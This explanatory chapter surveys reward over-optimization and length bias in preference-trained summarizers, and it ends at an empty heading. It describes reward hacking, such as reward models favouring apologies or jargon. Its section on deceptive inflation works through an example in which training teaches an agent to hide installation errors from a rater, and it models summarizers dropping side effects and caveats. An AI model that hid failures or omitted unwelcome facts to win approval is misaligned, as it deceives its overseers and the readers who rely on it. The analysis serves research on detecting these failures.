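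Light training mostly replaces B with A, so quality rises. Once B has almost disappeared, a higher reward can come only from replacing A with C. A test on the original model's outputs would hardly reveal the problem, because C is so rare in those outputs.

Later research has confirmed the pattern beyond Reddit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured quality with a stronger reward model and found that optimizing a weaker one eventually lowered the score the stronger one gave. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two models' scores grows predictably as optimization increases. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows that growth, according to the survey, but each round helps less than the one before.

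Summarizers and assistants exploit different features under different rewards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning learned to write answers that were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Early in its training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%.

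### ROUGE as a training target

Over-optimization also occurs with fixed formulas such as ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models by generating up to 2,048 summaries of each post with the smaller supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by a reward model, and quality peaked after fewer samples.

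ROUGE also became less informative as the summarizer improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the feedback model, which is no better than chance. People also found the feedback model's pairs harder to judge, and two labelers agreed on only about 60% of them. But the larger reward model still matched labelers 62% of the time, and choosing the longer summary matched them 56% of the time.

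Poor references are a likely cause. Once labelers usually prefer the model's summary to the reference, similarity to the reference is no longer a good measure of quality. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found evidence for this on two news datasets. On one, people gave the references an average of 3.94 out of 5 for relevance, and ROUGE's rank correlation with human ratings of relevance was 0.72. On the other, the references averaged 3.00 and the correlation was 0.30.

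Their annotators also rated most automatic systems above the references, and judged only 37% of references in the second dataset faithful to the article. Reddit references have similar problems, since users write them quickly for their own posts. After controlling for length, OpenAI's labelers preferred the feedback model's summaries to these hurried references 65% of the time, which is a much weaker result than beating carefully written summaries.

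### What drove the labelers' choices?

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,000 of the released comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label each summary's properties, such as whether it was fluent or contained invented facts. When people preferred one summary to another, every property found only in the preferred summary counted as beating every property found only in the other. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each property's strength from these results.

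| Property of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Expresses ideas unambiguously | 0.059 |
| Matches the post's style | 0.050 |
| Is fluent | 0.043 |
| Reuses a large share of the post's content | 0.040 |
| Has no facts that are off the main focus | 0.038 |
| Has no invented facts | 0.038 |
| Is in the longest quarter, by characters | 0.034 |
| Is in the shortest quarter, by characters | 0.014 |
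| Has many invented facts | 0.007 |

In this version of the model, a property's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Being in the longest quarter of summaries beats being in the shortest about 71% of the time, and having no invented facts beats having many about 85% of the time. Great length ranked only eighth among the favoured properties on Reddit, but first in a separate set of rated news summaries. Hu and colleagues attribute the news result to the extra detail a longer summary can provide.

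The top result suggests that labelers judged importance partly by the post's purpose. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, a summary that omits the question leaves out the reason for the post. This standard is sensible for Reddit, but a reward model that learned it might give too little weight to a side effect in a drug-trial report, where the reader's decision matters more than the writer's purpose.

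The method can't fully separate the causes of people's preferences. Longer summaries tend to cover more of the post, so a preference for one property can be mistaken for a preference for the other. The coverage measure counts reused text whether or not it is important. GPT-4 also made mistakes; in a manual check of 50 summaries, it was right 83% of the time about whether a fact belonged to the post's main focus.

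The choice of comparisons also affects what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on different sets of 2,000 comparisons from the same release. One set contained the comparisons labelers agreed on most, and another a realistic mix of easy and hard ones. The table shows how well each reward model's scores correlated with expert ratings of news summaries.

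| Training comparisons | Factual consistency | Selection of important content |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Mixture of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Comparisons with high agreement may often involve an obvious error, so they would train the reward model to detect mistakes. Harder comparisons may more often involve two accurate summaries with different facts, so they would train it more on which facts a summary should include. This explanation is a guess, but the results are a reason not to keep only the comparisons that everyone agrees on. A reward model trained only on those might be good at detecting false statements and worse at detecting that something important is missing.

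### Reproducing the result

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge, they confirmed that larger models gained more from feedback training. Their models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

They also found that the preferred summaries in the comparison data had a median length of 32 tokens, only two more than the rejected ones. Yet the feedback-trained models of Stiennon and colleagues tended to write near the top of the 24-to-48-token range. A weak preference for length in the data can have a large effect because training makes every summary longer until it nears the token limit. Huang and colleagues also point to a technical cause of excess length. If the training code hides the token that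 marks the end of a summary, the model never learns to stop.

The 2020 experiment left open whether a summarizer learns more from comparisons than from an equal number of good examples. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) had the same labelers produce both. A model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons significantly outperformed one trained on 20,000 examples, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as each example. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. Part of the improvement on Reddit may therefore have come from replacing hurried user summaries with careful human judgment, but comparisons had their own advantage once there were enough of them.

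Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) raised a doubt about the Bradley-Terry model in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, an analysis of 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Votes between versions of the same chatbot were more one-sided than the chatbots' scores implied. When the scores predicted that one version would win 70% of the time, the corrected figure was 76%. Reward models might have a similar problem, because their training data mix pairs from one model with pairs from different sources, as the Reddit comparisons did. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because each Arena score applies to a whole chatbot, while a reward model scores individual answers.

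The 2020 definition of coverage is still in use. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes it almost word for word in a prompt that asks an LLM judge to choose between summaries. The human labelers learned what counted as important through months of training and feedback, but the judge has only the written definition.

### Giving each summary its own length budget

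Wu and colleagues also changed how labelers dealt with length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, labelers were to treat those lengths as budgets and decide which summary had used its budget better. The coverage guideline penalized trivial details and required that "there should be no other more important information omitted from the summary", which is very close to a definition of selection error.

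In the drug-trial example, a 10-word summary that states only the benefit has a loss of 6.5, the lowest possible at that length. A 20-word summary with the benefit and the patient's story has a loss of 6, although 2.5 was possible. The longer summary is better on total loss, but the shorter one is better when each is compared with the best possible summary of its length, because the longer one's loss is 3.5 higher than it had to be.

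This kind of rating measures how far a summary is from the best one of the same length. It doesn't determine how long a summary should be, since a perfect 10-word summary and a perfect 40-word summary would get the same rating. Wu and colleagues set the length separately, with limits of 128 to 384 tokens. The method is also hard for labelers, who have to imagine what a better summary of the same length would contain.

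To summarize a book, the model first summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then combined 10 to 13 of those summaries into a new one, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers judged each summary only against the text that had gone into it, so if the model dropped an important clue from a passage, labelers at the next level couldn't tell that it was missing. The finished summaries often left out important details, and on average people rated them well below human-written ones.

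Length had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so Wu and colleagues didn't need to correct for it. The budget instruction may be the reason, but the texts and models also differed from those in the Reddit experiment. A direct test would be to give two groups of labelers the same pairs of summaries and mention budgets to only one group.

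## Why longer summaries win, and what happens when length is controlled

Wu and colleagues asked labelers to judge each summary relative to its length. Another way to control for length is to make the summaries equally long before comparing them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried this with LLM judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four open-weight models summarized 200 Guardian science articles published between July and October 2025. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then read each article with two of its summaries and picked the better one.

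The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to a word budget, the longer one won about 57%. No people rated the summaries, so the experiment measures how consistent the judges are, not whether they agree with human readers.

### A word budget for every summary

The budget was 10% of the article's length, give or take a tenth. A summary of a 1,000-word article could therefore have 90 to 110 words. Models often miss such a target. GPT-OSS-120b, the most accurate of the four summarizers, hit the range with 60% of its first drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air with only 7%. Zarei and colleagues enforced the budget with an existing method called Divide-Verify-Refine:

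1. A program counts the words in the draft.
2. If the count is outside the range, the program tells the model the count, the target and the difference, and asks for a rewrite. It doesn't specify which facts to add or cut.
3. After five failed drafts, the model starts again in a new conversation with a lower stated limit, first 80% of the target and then 60%. The program still checks each draft against the real target.
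4. After 100 drafts, the program keeps the closest one. Only 4 of the 800 summaries got this far.

The average gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about 1. The drop from 74% to 57% does not measure length bias alone, because the loop also changed what the summaries contained. First drafts that missed the range were mostly too short, and GLM-4.5-Air's median draft reached 23% of its target. For a 1,000-word article, the comparison would be between a 23-word summary and one of 80 or 90 words, which almost certainly covers more. When a draft was too short, the rewrite request also included an invitation to "include more important details". Some of the original 74% therefore probably reflected a sound preference for fuller summaries.

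### Judges favour the summary next to the article

When the summaries were nearly equal in length, their order had a large effect on the judges' choices. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If a judge picks the first summary both times, or the second both times, its choice depends on position. When the judges had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120b did this in about a quarter of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did it in 53% when the article came before the summaries.

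The favoured position depended on the layout. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs. With the article at the bottom, that figure fell to 7%, and the judge more often picked the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better.

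Developers who train on a judge's choices can randomize the order of the summaries so that this effect favors neither one on average, but it still adds noise. Suppose a judge decides half of all pairs by position and picks the better summary 80% of the time in the rest. With random order, the better summary wins 65% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39 and a 65% win rate to 0.62, so the reward model would learn less than half of the real difference.

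Zarei and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the judges declare a tie and having them write an analysis of each summary before comparing the pair on four separate criteria. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. However, the judges now called most pairs a tie, and they named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

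Even with both changes, verdicts on *informativeness* (how much of the article's important content a summary preserves) differed between the two orders in a median of 43% of pairs, compared with 4% for fluency. This is a serious weakness for detecting selection error, because two fluent summaries of equal length are most likely to differ in informativeness. All four judges are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

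### More content or more words?

The drug-trial report shows which comparisons separate a preference for extra content from a preference for length itself.

| Summary A | Summary B | What it means if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and side effect, 20 words | Benefit, side effect and trial design, 30 words | Unclear, because B has more facts and more words |
| Benefit and side effect, 20 words | The same two facts, padded to 30 words | The judge rewards length itself |
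| Benefit and side effect, padded to 30 words | Benefit, side effect and trial design, 30 words | The judge values the extra fact |

The Guardian comparisons without a budget resemble the top row. Adding words without changing the content, as in the middle row, directly tests the judge for length bias.

Comparing two summarizers requires their whole operational curves of loss against length, because a longer default summary may only be another point on the same curve. The curves can also cross, with one summarizer losing less at 20 words and the other at 40. A single length budget of 10% tests only one point on each curve, so it would not show whether they cross.

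### Desirability and information mass

In a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to explain why length affects win rates. (They are a different group from the one behind *DecipherPref*.) They divide the quality of an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

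D is *desirability*, the probability that a judge accepts the answer regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. H is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy. They assume that D and H add together, and test this by varying one while trying to hold the other steady.

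To vary information mass, they had GPT-4 answer 805 general instructions normally, concisely and in detail. The prompts asked for "the most crucial points only" in concise answers and thorough coverage of everything relevant in detailed ones. GPT-4 then compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones, and 25 researchers and technology professionals made the same kind of comparison. Normal answers have a win rate of 50% by definition.

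| Answers | Win rate against normal answers, GPT-4 | Win rate against normal answers, people | Win rate at similar length, GPT-4 | Win rate at similar length, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16% | 11% | 28% | 30% |
| Detailed | 66% | 62% | 55% | 56% |

Entropy and win rate both rose from concise to normal to detailed answers. People rated the concise answers even lower than GPT-4 did, so the preference for fuller answers wasn't unique to GPT-4.

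More information didn't always help. In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers to fit set word ranges. Answers averaging 708 words beat the normal ones 71% of the time. At 913 words the win rate fell to 67%, although average entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, because very long answers tend to become less consistent.

The last two columns of the table come from *AdapAlpaca*, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference from the same 200-word range. The match is loose because a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer both fall in the lowest range, so the concise answers' low win rate at "similar" length may partly reflect a remaining difference in length.

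A common alternative is to estimate statistically what the win rate would be at equal length. For the concise answers, this *length-controlled win rate* is 35%. People's win rate for those answers at similar length, 30%, is a fairer benchmark than the 11% Hu and colleagues use to criticize the statistic, because the 11% includes the effect of length, which the statistic is designed to remove. Against people's win rates at similar length, the statistic is off by 6 points for the concise answers and 2 for the detailed ones, instead of 24 and 7.

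Hu and colleagues also compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after preference training with DPO. The training made answers 39% to 45% longer and raised the win rate against GPT-4 at every size.

| Model size | Gain in win rate, ordinary comparison | Gain in win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
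| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

By these figures, at least two thirds of the gain remains after length matching. But all the win rates are below 20%, and at rates that low, a percentage point reflects a larger difference in preference the closer the rate is to zero. Converting the win rates into Bradley-Terry scores reduces the remaining share of the gain to between 53% and 67%, which implies that length accounts for 33% to 47%. In OpenAI's Reddit experiment, length accounted for about a third of the preference gap, at the low end of that range. Both results suggest that preference training improved the content as well as adding length, though neither measures how much of a source the models retained.

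### What entropy counts in a summary

Hu and colleagues studied general instructions, where most of the information in an answer comes from the model. When someone asks for a history of the bicycle, the prompt contains almost none of the answer. In summarization, the prompt contains the whole document, and this changes what conditional entropy measures. The entropy of a summary splits into two parts:

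H(S) = I(S;T) + H(S|T)

I(S;T) is the information that the summary carries about the source. H(S|T) is the uncertainty about the summary that remains once the source is known. For summaries, information mass would be H(S|T), so it would count everything in the summary that the source doesn't determine, such as wording and invented details.

In the set of trials where half succeed and half fail, four one-line summarizers show the problem. All quantities are in bits.

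| Summarizer | Total entropy | Information about the result | Entropy given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the correct result in the same word | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States the correct result, choosing at random between two synonyms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| States the correct result and invents a patient's age from four options | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin between "worked" and "failed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

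The summarizer that invents an age has the most entropy given the result, and the one that is always right has none. The coin toss has the same entropy as the harmless choice of synonyms. A summarizer that always produces its most probable output would have zero entropy given the source, whether it kept every fact or none.

Hu and colleagues use von Neumann's formula for the entropy of a matrix, following earlier work on language models. Their numbers aren't exactly Shannon entropies, so the identity doesn't apply to them directly. Still, this kind of entropy measures variety in the text, not whether the source supports the text. Their finding that judges like fuller answers stands, but their measure can't show that a winning summary retained more of its source.

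### Adding words to a correct answer

Another of their tests comes closer to holding content fixed: they compared GPT-4's answer with the same answer pasted three times in a row. As judges, GPT-4 preferred the single copy and Llama 3 70B gave similar results. The much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the repeated answers a markedly higher win rate, which shows that a weak judge can reward words that add nothing.

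Repetition is easy to spot, so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a subtler test for length bias in *One Bias After Another*. They collected correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect answers, averaging 184. A language model then rewrote the correct answers to be wordier, keeping each solution but raising the average to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

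| Reward model | Chooses the concise correct answer | Chooses the verbose correct answer | Chooses the verbose correct answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 47% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 76% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 81% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 76% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 70% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. It scored 84% on the verbose answers because of their length. The other four had the opposite bias and often ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected.

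The last column shows the effect of a correction inside the reward model. Just before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the verbose correct answers and over the concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

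h′ = h − (p·h)p

The final layer scores h′ instead of h. The correction brought the verbose results closer to the concise ones for all five reward models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction removed DeBERTa's length bias, but its accuracy stayed near chance because removing the bias doesn't make a model better at identifying correct answers.

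The verbose rewrites included extra explanation and context, so some of the added words were useful. Summaries would allow a stricter test, because a writer could double a summary's length without adding any fact from the source, and readers could check that both versions answer the same questions.

### Removing the correlation between length and reward

According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Singhal and others found in 2023 that length strongly influenced the results of RLHF, often outweighing other features. Singhal's group proposed remedies including balanced training data, stronger KL penalties and an explicit length penalty. A fixed penalty per word works like the length bonus in the drug-trial example with its sign reversed.

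Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, thought a fixed penalty was too crude because the relationship between length and reward isn't linear. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they continued training the reward model on human preferences while penalizing any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. They alternated between training the two networks, switching every eight steps.

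The reward models were tested on pairs of answers to general prompts. In 58% of the pairs, people had preferred the longer answer. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

| Reward model | When people preferred the longer answer | When people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 81% | 57% |
| Qwen, corrected | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 81% | 48% |
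| Gemma, corrected | 69% | 66% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the losses in one column offset the gains in the other. They then used each Qwen reward model to label data for DPO. Using the corrected reward model instead of the uncorrected one shortened the resulting assistant's answers from an average of 254 tokens to 174 and raised its win rate against the model before DPO from 62% to 67%. So shorter answers weren't necessarily worse, at least for general prompts with GPT-4 as the judge.

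In the small network's fit, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. An unbiased reward for summaries would produce a similar curve, although Zhao and colleagues treat the curve as the shape of the bias. The first few facts remove most of the distortion and later ones remove less, so a reward equal to −d would also rise steeply and then flatten. For the four lowest-distortion summaries of the drug trial, the correlation between length and −d is 0.94, even though −d contains no bonus for length. A correction that forced this correlation to zero would remove much of the reward for including more facts.

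Wang and colleagues start from a better definition, in which a reward is *counterfactually invariant* to length if it would give the same score to the same answer at a different length. This states the middle row of the padding table as a rule. But they point out that it is very hard to turn a 100-word answer into an otherwise identical 50-word one, so they train for a weaker condition. They sort answers into groups by length and penalize differences in the distribution of rewards between groups. For summaries, this overcorrects in the same way as removing the correlation, because longer summaries usually do contain more information.

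Zhao and colleagues write that people often prefer more detailed answers in tasks such as summarization, and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Measuring completeness separately would show how much of the correlation to keep.

### When a length penalty makes answers overconfident

Correcting length bias can also make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with two different length penalties. The larger penalty subtracted 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run four times and compared the results with training without a penalty.

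| Measure | No penalty | Higher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

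They call this *reward bias substitution* and use a mathematical example to show when it happens. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with a variance of 1 in the reference model's outputs. The learned reward is the sum of the three, although only quality matters. Under KL-penalized training, deleting length from the reward changes the average quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference model's outputs. The average confidence changes by the same formula, with the correlation between length and confidence in place of ρ. With β = 1, four reference models give four different results.

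| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing length from the reward raises confidence, which matches the direction of the change in the Llama experiment. If quality means completeness, summaries probably resemble the bottom row, because longer summaries usually cover more. Removing the reward for length would then make the average summary less complete, even if the original reward overvalued length.

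The corrected reward is the same function in all four rows, so its scores on a fixed set of test answers are identical. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test based on such scores can tell a successful correction from a harmful one. To tell the two apart, developers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among a model's outputs, and then measure what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

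They also retested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and others published in 2025. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correction left four of the five reward models favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The same-prompt result is the relevant one for summarization because a summarizer learns from differences between summaries of the same document.

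Lamparth and colleagues didn't test summaries, but a summarizer trained with a length penalty could save words in the same way as their Llama model. "May relieve pain in some patients" takes six words, while "relieves pain" takes two and sounds more certain. A word count would show only that the summary is shorter, so a test of the penalty should also check whether summaries keep the source's qualifications.

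## Leaving out unwelcome content: side effects, caveats and failures

Missing caveats are harder for raters to catch than invented facts. A rater can check for an invented fact by taking a sentence from the summary and looking for support in the source. A missing caveat leaves no sentence to look up, so the rater has to read the whole source, judge which facts matter, and notice that one of them isn't in the summary.

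OpenAI's labelers could read each source in full because Reddit posts are short. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records that average about 580 sentences per admission, and its budget didn't cover having clinicians read them in full. Raters who can't read the source have to judge a summary mostly by how it reads.

### When raters see only the summary

In the extreme case, raters never see the document. Their choices between two summaries then can't depend on it, so the reward that best predicts those choices is a function u(s) of the summary alone. The solution for KL-penalized training becomes

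π(s|t) ∝ π₀(s|t) exp(u(s)/β)

The document t now enters only through the reference model π₀.

Suppose a drug trial found a serious side effect, and the reference model mentions it in 90% of its summaries. Raters who see only the summaries find those without the side effect more pleasant to read and score them 2 points higher. With β at 1, training lowers the share of summaries that mention the side effect from 90% to 55%. With β at 0.5, the share falls to 14%. As β approaches zero, the trained model writes whichever summary scores highest among those the reference model might have written. If the reference model gives every summary a nonzero probability, the trained model writes the same summary for every document, so the summary carries no information about any of them.

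Raters may try to account for side effects that a summary omits. Suppose one trial in five finds a serious side effect, and the reference model never invents one. A rater who knows how the reference model behaves can work out that only about 2% of the summaries that mention no side effect leave out one that the trial found. After training with β at 0.5, the figure is about 18%, so a rater who still assumes 2% will trust these summaries too much.

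### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed preference training when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, an agent carries out a task whose outcome has a true value G. The rater sees an incomplete record, such as a log file, forms a belief about what the agent did, and compares records by the value that belief leads the rater to expect. The training algorithm is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it learns this expected value, G_obs, instead of G.

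The rater can be wrong in two directions:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimation error

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimation error

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to another way of behaving. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and its work looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification*, spending effort on proving how well it did, if its average underestimation error is lower but its work is actually worse. They define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so an agent can deceive without intending to.

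Their main result assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the behaviour that looks best to the rater. If that behaviour isn't really the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best, then the trained agent must show more deceptive inflation, overjustification or both than the best behaviour does.

The reasoning is short. Let J be the average true value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average value as the rater sees it. The definitions of the two errors give

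J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The trained agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best behaviour, so J_obs − J is larger for the trained agent. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher or its underestimation error lower. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification. Lang and colleagues note that the result also covers DPO.

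In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The agent can let the log record any error, or add a command that hides errors. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early or hid a failure, so the rater values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

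| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and records errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the rater is fairly suspicious. Recording errors becomes the better strategy only if the rater thinks a log that lists no errors has more than a five in six chance of omitting a failure.

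Too much suspicion from raters also causes problems. In another example, the log shows no output when the agent successfully installs NumPy, a Python library. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that no output means success, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater doesn't want. Similarly, if a rater sees only part of the source, a summarizer could add routine details to convince the rater that nothing was left out.

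The result can apply to summaries if we treat "what happened" as the document together with its summary and assume the rater sees only the summary. This is an interpretation, since Lang and colleagues tested simulated raters on installation tasks. Their theorem also omits the KL penalty.

The researchers tried giving the learning algorithm the rater's beliefs as input. In three of four test settings, it found the best behaviour, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the trained agent still hid errors. A log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices couldn't show how much each kind of success was worth. The researchers suggest letting raters question the agent about the facts that affect its reward, or combining many cheap partial reviews with a few expensive full ones.

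### Scientific summaries that drop the limits of a study

A summary can keep a finding but leave out its limitations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such omissions in 4,900 summaries by ten language models, the newest from early 2025. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

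They called a conclusion *generalized* if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action. They called other conclusions *restricted*. For example, a trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

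Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The table shows results for newer models on the 100 medical abstracts, 80 with restricted conclusions and 20 with generalized ones. The last column shows results for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Restricted conclusions made broader | Generalized conclusions made narrower | Restricted conclusions made broader, accuracy prompt |
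|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 61 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 | 5 of 20 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 | 2 of 20 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

A summarizer that was merely careless about scope would probably broaden restricted conclusions about as often as it narrowed generalized ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, at 18% and 15%. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 15% of the generalized ones, so it was clearly biased toward broader claims. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the last column except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

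Expert human summaries didn't have the same bias. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those from NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarize research for other doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with university press releases.

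Lack of space explains some of these changes, such as leaving out "through 26 weeks", but changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" doesn't save any words. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed the past tense to the present in 41 of 200 summaries of abstracts and made the opposite change in 8. Length can't explain that difference, but a habit of writing summaries in the present tense could.

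Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may lead models to overgeneralize, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones. They didn't compare any model before and after that training. As possible support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, broadened fewer conclusions than some other new models. This is weak evidence, because a preview model may already have gone through preference training. They also suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often do so in their own papers.

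Lang and colleagues list Claude among the models trained with RLHF or a variant, yet none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. So if preference training causes the bias, it does so only with some sets of comparisons or some ways of using them.

The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model picks its most probable next token, than at 0.7, where it picks more randomly. So in at least some cases, the models' most probable wording was narrower than the wording they produced at 0.7.

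### What clinical summaries leave out

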